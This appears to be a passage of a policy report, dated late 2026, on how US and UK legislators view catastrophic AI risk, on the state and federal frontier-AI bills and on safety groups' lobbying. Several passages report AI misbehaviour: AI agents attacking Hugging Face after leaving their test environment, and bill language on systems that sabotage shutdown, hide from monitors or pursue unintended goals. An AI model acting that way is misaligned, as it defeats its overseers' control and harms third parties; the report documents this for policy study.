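By mid-2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, found a clear party divide. She used statements and bills to classify 256 members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent held the view most common in the other.

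Mathur emailed all the members to check how she had sorted them. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Many of the replies came from anxious Democratic press staff who said that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California, for instance, had warned at a roundtable that the country could face "a revolution" if it didn't prepare for AI, but his office then sent a statement that also praised the technology's innovation. Mathur moved a dozen Democrats, including Min, from "critical" to "mixed", which lowered the critical group's share of the party by about nine percentage points. The only Republican office to object wanted its member to count as very positive.

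So the Democratic figure partly reflects how members want to appear. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending affects members, and some Democrats share the Republicans' worry about China.

A larger problem is that "critical" and "positive" don't measure concern about catastrophic risk. Mathur's example of a critical member is Ron Wyden, who wanted rules to protect Americans' privacy, and her example of a positive one is Mike Lee of Utah, who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. A person could hold either view whether or not they thought AI might kill everyone. Several of the Democrats she interviewed were worried about lost jobs, the cost of data centres or what chatbots tell children.

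### Agreeing on the dangers, not on the rules

Roe and Mathur can both be right, because people can take AGI seriously without wanting guardrails. A Republican, for example, may expect AGI soon and conclude that the US should build it faster.

There is some direct evidence from local officials that the parties differ more on AI regulation than on what they expect AI to do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, town and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's likely effects between 2025 and 2050. Across both parties, 83 per cent expected more surveillance, 69 per cent expected more misinformation, and 62 per cent thought AI would be good for American innovation.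 But Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation, including rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

The party gap on regulation narrowed between the two surveys:

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 per cent. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT's release probably contributed a lot to the growing support for regulation, though they can't rule out other causes. They expect further jumps as AI advances.

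These answers don't show whether the officials believed AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The parties agreed mostly about familiar effects, such as surveillance and misinformation. About a quarter of officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs. The survey also left out state legislators, who have done much of the lawmaking on AI.

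In Congress, the gap over regulation seems to have widened since then. A House task force set up in 2024 had 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of that cooperation "ground to a halt", and said Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. Magaziner was describing the other party's president, but two Republicans, Troy Downing of Montana and Vince Fong of California, also told Mathur that Democrats want heavier regulation than Republicans do. If the same local officials were asked again today, the Republican figure could be higher because of the break-ins or lower because of Trump.

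### British MPs

The best survey of British MPs is also from 2023. YouGov polled 108 of them that May for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI and only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* covers the questions about particular uses and reports that 67 per cent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, which is a present-day nuisance rather than a catastrophe. These figures are a poor guide to what MPs think now, because the 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons.

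Parliamentarians' actions provide more recent evidence. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction, and in March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed amending a cyber security bill, using text that ControlAI, a campaign group, had helped draft. Members of more than one party were evidently willing to act on the issue, but these actions don't show how many others agree with them.

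### What congressional aides think

In early 2026, 57 per cent of the congressional aides who answered a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI. Another 37 per cent wanted only federal rules, the approach Trump favoured. Support for the combination was almost identical across parties, at 57.5 per cent of Republican aides and 57 per cent of Democratic aides, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. HillFaith describes itself as a Christian ministry to congressional staff in *New Survey Reveals Strong Skepticism Among Congressional Aides*, a press release about a different poll.

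This evidence is weaker than it looks. HillFaith doesn't give the number of aides who replied or explain how CNCT chose them. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) also gives no sample size, though it presents the result as a glimpse of what 12,000 aides prefer. The wording probably raised support for the mix too, since few people object to a combination described as reasonable in the question. State rules alone and presidential orders got 3 per cent each, which brings the total to 100 and leaves nobody undecided or opposed to regulation. The survey was about which level of government should write the rules, so an aide could choose the mix without having any view on how dangerous AI is.

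In April 2026, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' regular survey of chiefs of staff and other top aides, found that 6 per cent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to Americans, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. Punchbowl News also found that 11 per cent thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in that Congress, while 43 per cent expected a law to protect children online. Among Republican staff, 18 per cent thought the framework was likely to pass, compared with 5 per cent of Democratic staff.

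The samples are small. *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* had 85 respondents, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans, so 6 per cent is about five people. Aides were also guessing what voters cared about, not reporting their own concerns. Still, an aide who thinks voters are indifferent has less reason to spend time on the subject.

Such surveys are easy to overinterpret. An earlier article based on the Canvass was headlined *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, but the respondents were staffers. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed a much larger group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, but asked how they use AI, not whether they fear it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of them say AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier.

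### Votes

Congress does not simply divide by party on AI, and two of its best-known votes on the subject were nearly unanimous. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans had proposed, so nearly all the Republicans who were mostly positive about AI voted to let states keep regulating it. Mathur suggests that so many people had condemned the moratorium by the time it reached the Senate that Republican senators had almost no choice but to oppose it. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

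Neither vote required members to take a position on catastrophic risk. A senator could oppose the moratorium to protect children, musicians or states' rights, and the other vote concerned fake pornography, which hardly anyone wants to defend. The votes show that Republicans can view AI favourably and still support some rules, but they don't show how many members would accept limits on frontier models.

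### After September 2026

All the surveys and codings above predate the alarm of September 2026. Amram (2026) published a newer count, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, on 19 November, after the midterms. It found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the Congress that meets in January earn an A or a B on Amram's scale, meaning they have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

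Amram's count is about eight times Roe's list of about 20, but the two aren't directly comparable. Roe was looking for members who take AGI seriously, while Amram was looking for any who had spoken seriously about catastrophe. Chuck Schumer, who has been cautious about particular measures, gets a B. An election also came between the two counts. Some of the increase is probably real, though, because dozens of members spoke up in September alone.

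Amram says that another tracker, DConAI, covers more topics but has probably had less human checking. Automated grades can be hard to interpret without that checking. OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians*, an undated scorecard, gives perfect marks on AI governance to Margaret Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, with a stated confidence of only 66 and 60 per cent respectively.

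Some Republicans have also joined organised efforts on AI safety. In November, they made up 7 of the 26 founding members of the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Moran, a Republican, chairs it with Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The caucus's announcement listed loss of control among the dangers. But seven is a small fraction of House Republicans, joining a caucus requires little of a member, and this one promises "targeted" measures that won't threaten innovation.

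Some of the rest had heard the warnings and rejected them. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans on Capitol Hill who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings in late September as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrust the largest companies that make it. Raw Story is a left-leaning site and its evidence is anecdotal, so the article can't establish how common this view is. Another warning about extinction is unlikely to win over Republicans like these, but they might still vote for outside audits because they don't believe what the companies say.

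Members who believe the warnings don't all want the same law. The Straits Times reported that Democrats were split in September between Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and narrower steps, such as tougher safety reviews or a duty to report catastrophic risks. The members Amram graded A or B include supporters of each approach.

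## Which safety proposals have become bills or laws?

As of early December 2026, California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Congress has passed none. The state laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage this risk and to report serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures, up to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but these are still in committee or exist only as drafts.

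| Main requirement | Leading measure | Sponsors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | California's SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Law since September 2025 |
| Outside audit | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Government testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
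| Duty to take reasonable precautions | Unpublished Senate draft | Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz, John Thune | Talks stalled in September |
| Shutdown capability | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |

Federal bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

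### California's two attempts

California tried for stricter rules first. In February 2024 Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's outside sponsors. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, probably more than any developer had used by then. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have supervised developers, and the attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules even if nobody had been hurt.

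Companies and researchers who release their models openly objected to the shutdown rule. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run or alter a copy, and the developer can't switch those copies off. Wiener's first set of amendments limited the rule to copies the developer controlled. They also exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train and made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying another developer's model responsible for the result.

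In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for. He dropped the new division and the perjury penalty. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The changes also removed most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

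The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it should have considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold, so his objection to the focus on large models can't have been decisive by itself.

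After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its final report in June 2025, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. He also proposed outside audits from 2030, but dropped them before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

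| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a risk framework and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

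The main difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer if a court found its precautions inadequate, while a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing weak precautions and following them. This change made SB 53 much easier for companies to accept, won over the governor, and turned Anthropic from a lukewarm supporter into a firm one.

New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53, and the final version dropped the ban on release. The act still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

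Legislators elsewhere have also taken up bills on frontier AI, including SB 315 in Illinois. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill under which AI companies would publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

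### Outside audits

SB 53 leaves each company to judge whether its own precautions are good enough. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed two more California laws that began to change that. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, due by 2029.

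Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a national system of this kind. They first released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 but did not formally introduce it, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It also covered the workforce, education and research, and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

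Much of the disclosure part of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes almost word for word from California's SB 53. Both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

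The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the department.

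The main advance on SB 53 is the role of licensed verifiers. They would judge whether a company's promises were adequate, while auditors would check whether the company had kept them. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, would report at least every six months, and would cover models used only internally. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

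How strict this would be depends on which precautions count as acceptable. The bill requires them to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promised $500 billion in benefits and had a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may allow developers to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

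Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, which is a weakness. The bill tries to compensate by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and by letting the department revoke the licence of any verifier that approved inadequate precautions. However, licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Whistleblowers would also have no channel for reporting violations, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

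Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October. It has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. Requiring a judge's approval might prevent an arbitrary shutdown, but the delay could matter a great deal if the danger were imminent.

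### Government testing and a duty of care

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require the Energy Department, whose laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, to start a programme within 90 days of enactment to test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

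The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it had gone no further by June 2026. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the framework would have government and independent experts test models continuously, and auditors verify that a model met federal standards before release. A framework has even less legal standing than a bill, but Cantwell could chair the committee in the new Congress and decide which bills it considers.

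In September, Cruz was negotiating a bill with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thune, the Republican majority leader. Sources close to the talks thought it was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterms. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce it the following week. LaCasse says Coxon's resignation, two days earlier, was a large part of the motive. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bill as a revival, so the resignation more likely sped up an existing effort than started one.

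The three senators, two of them Republicans, were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That is close to the "reasonable care" requirement in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The senators' draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

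On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the opportunity to act before the midterms had essentially gone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the senators' talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election.

Hawley meanwhile tried a different approach with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against an agent that they knew, or should have known, could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Hawley as saying that companies would then have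 "every incentive" to keep their products safe. Liability spares the government from writing technical standards, but it works mostly after the damage has occurred, so it is little help against human extinction.

### Shutdown capability

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, or shut the whole system down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

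Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The term includes sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also includes loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The department could then order a response in proportion to the danger, from slowing the system to turning it off. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

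The bill might not cover the incident its sponsors were reacting to. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Lieu could answer that the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model the agents used. Amending the bill to cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act already does, would remove the doubt.

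Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, is sympathetic to the bill, but it is with the Homeland Security Committee, whose agenda he doesn't control. He opposes a moratorium on AI but supports requiring kill switches. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he and Lieu both hoped for a bipartisan law in the "lame duck" session between the election and January. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, which will help him if the bill has to wait.

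### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published their proposal on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the proposal, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

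The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the act's penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

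Such penalties require a clear definition of the offence, which is hard to write. A summary from early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN. The Los Angeles Times describes the version three weeks later as covering systems that exceed human ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A system that only matched human performance might be illegal under the first wording and legal under the second. Under either wording, developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they may have broken the law. The pause would partly solve this problem by stopping them earlier.

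Guthrie objects that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would carry on regardless. The bill's summary commits the US to work for a worldwide ban, but doesn't make the American ban conditional on it. The proposal never had much chance in a Republican Congress, and many Democrats prefer narrower rules.

### Why the states moved first

A California bill needs a majority in each chamber and the signature of the governor, who has belonged to the same party as those majorities since 2019. In Congress, a single committee chair can stop a bill, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to pass one. The FRONTIER Act has to get through two House committees, because the Speaker referred it to both Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The House then had only one week in session between its summer recess and the election. States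 can also block strong bills, as the SB 1047 veto shows, but California's legislature was able to return with another one within months.

Industry lobbying has affected both state and federal government, though its aims have shifted. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules. In September 2026, it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. Hawley distrusts industry's new support for regulation because the companies want to help write the rules and want an antitrust exemption that would let them collaborate.

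The hardest dispute is about pre-emption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a national framework that overrides state laws. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft offered too little protection against the dangers of advanced AI.

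Companies and many Republicans want one set of rules nationwide. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and make conflicting demands, which would hurt small businesses most. That may be true of rules on chatbots or age verification, but the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent $1 billion on AI. Few companies have spent that much, and Keith's report of the panel gives little reason to doubt that they can afford to comply with several similar state laws.

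Fiefia told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states need to be able to respond to new dangers. He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. State and federal rules would then rarely conflict, and there would be less reason to abolish the state rules.

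They disagree about whether federal law should set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling in some areas by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws. She may also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

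Pre-emption is therefore the obstacle, but Democrats could also accept it in exchange for a stronger law. In June, as AFP notes, Anthropic argued that states should keep full power to make AI laws unless Congress passed a strong one. The bill it circulated in October would override some of California's rules, so it apparently considered its own draft strong enough. Lieu can accept pre-emption if the federal standard is reasonable, but would reject a ceiling. As more states pass laws, companies have more to gain from a national standard, so supporters of regulation can ask for more in return.

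Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't settle this alone. Lau and colleagues put them at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11, plus about 30 Republicans in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and the more than 40 ballot measures that passed were about data centres. The measures give a Republican senator little reason to think that voters want audits of frontier models.

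### The White House accord

Trump has preferred agreements with companies to legislation. Under his voluntary accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia promised internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, according to the Associated Press. It gives the government no new power to stop a model, and a company could break its promise without paying a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, similar failures could cost a large developer up to $1 million for each day of violation.

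The accord did move faster than legislation, since all six companies accepted outside auditors while the Senate had still not agreed on a draft. The value of the audits depends on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find. An earlier voluntary scheme gives some reason for doubt. In August the administration shared a security framework for new models with a handful of companies but kept its details from the public. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

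The administration can also go beyond voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power, but require the secretary to put the factual basis in writing and state what would end the suspension. A company worried about arbitrary government action might therefore prefer the law to the present arrangement.

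### An amendment in the UK

Labour promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill by March 2026. That month, British MPs who wanted rules for superintelligence proposed adding them to a bill the government already wanted to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped draft the text of their new clause, NC12. American legislators often add measures to the annual defence bill in a similar way.

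Adding a proposal to a bill is harder in Britain than in the US. A US committee chair can include a colleague's proposal even if the president dislikes it, but a British government with a majority can usually defeat any amendment it opposes. Many new clauses never reach a vote because the Speaker doesn't select them or their sponsors withdraw them after hearing from a minister. It isn't clear whether NC12 came to a vote. Campaign groups can still use such a clause to make the government state its position, and MPs can get one onto the order paper without the months of negotiation a US bill needs.

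## What happens when safety groups brief lawmakers and staff?

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing in 2024. A year and a half later it was helping an MP write an amendment, having got that far mostly by emailing strangers to ask for meetings. The fullest accounts of such meetings come from three people who held them: García Martínez of ControlAI; Orpheus, who met congressional staffers in 2023; and Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. All three are good sources on what people asked and how they reacted, but less reliable on what the meetings achieved, particularly since Green-Lowe was appealing for donations when he wrote and ControlAI also seeks funding.

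### Getting the meeting

In spring 2023, Orpheus had little political experience beyond student groups. He was helping the Center for AI Safety answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability, and wanted to know what policymakers would think of his ideas. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Few of them had ever spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

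He sent a short bulk email to staffers who handled technology policy, giving his affiliation, describing the center's work in a bullet point or two, and mentioning the comments he was writing. The number of replies impressed him, and he doubts he could have got as many meetings on another subject. As Orpheus and hath discuss, AI was prominent, few offices had made up their minds about it, and staffers with many other priorities were eager for someone to explain it.

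García Martínez started more selectively, by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. That was slow and didn't reach many people, so she began writing to the rest as well. More of them than she expected accepted a 45-minute briefing. If someone didn't answer, she kept writing. Nobody got angry, and a few thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that person is hard to reach.

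The Center for AI Policy also organised events to meet staffers who had never heard of it. It held panels on subjects they already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education, and happy hours where they could talk to researchers. Green-Lowe says his team then met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for 30 minutes each. The group held 406 meetings in just under two years, so this can't be true of Congress as a whole. Seeing staff from even half of its 535 members' offices every quarter would take more than 1,000 meetings a year. He presumably means a smaller set of key offices and committees, or a pace that the group reached only towards the end.

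### In the room

Orpheus usually met staffers in their offices or on Zoom. He began by asking whether they had questions about AI or would rather hear what he was working on, and most wanted him to start. He introduced himself and the center, said he focused on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined the ideas in his comments. Then he stopped to let them ask questions.

Some staffers asked more about extinction. Others wanted to know what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many questions were more basic, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier AI. Most people had no firm view on extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to find talk of it ridiculous. Quite a few said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some already worried about something like Skynet, the AI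 that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

García Martínez opens with other people's authority because she thinks her own won't carry the argument. If she says that AI could cause human extinction, the listener asks how, and she has to prove it from nothing. So she shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. The parliamentarian reads down the page and recognises names, including the heads of the companies building the technology. She can then ask what worries these people, and begin to explain how developers make AI systems. (Whether it's wise to mention extinction this early is a separate dispute.)

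She also brings evidence that voters care. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 79 per cent of people supported a UK regulator for AI and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that a system was safe before releasing it. She brings recent newspaper articles about AI risk too, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

Many of the objections she hears have little to do with the technical arguments about AI:

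| What the listener thinks | How García Martínez answers |
|---|---|
| Technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Scientists with no such interest give the same warning, and some employees have given up millions in equity to speak out |
| A company's board would stop a project that was too dangerous | She asks whether boards always prevent harm |
| Society couldn't even control social media, so it can't control this | Nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is before |
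| An AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people | It only has to work out that its developer's plan doesn't suit its own goals |
| ChatGPT is useless, so AI can't be a threat | She describes real cases of worrying behaviour by AI systems |

The last of these is fairly common. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She wrote both accounts before the attack on Hugging Face, after which her answer probably became easier to give.

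She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found it mattered more whether someone had studied computer science, had a child who worked in technology, or had worked on a problem like climate change, where countries have to act together. These are her impressions of people who agreed to meet her, so they can't show that the parties as a whole think alike.

Neither she nor Orpheus takes a warm reception as evidence that a meeting was useful. Staffers and politicians are polite to visitors as part of the job, and won't tell someone that the meeting was a waste of time. So both look for responses that take some effort. Orpheus counted it as a good sign when a staffer sent more questions, shared a draft the office was working on or introduced him to colleagues. That happened after a minority of his meetings, and he thinks most of the value came from those. Staffers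 also introduced him to two members of Congress.

### What offices ask for

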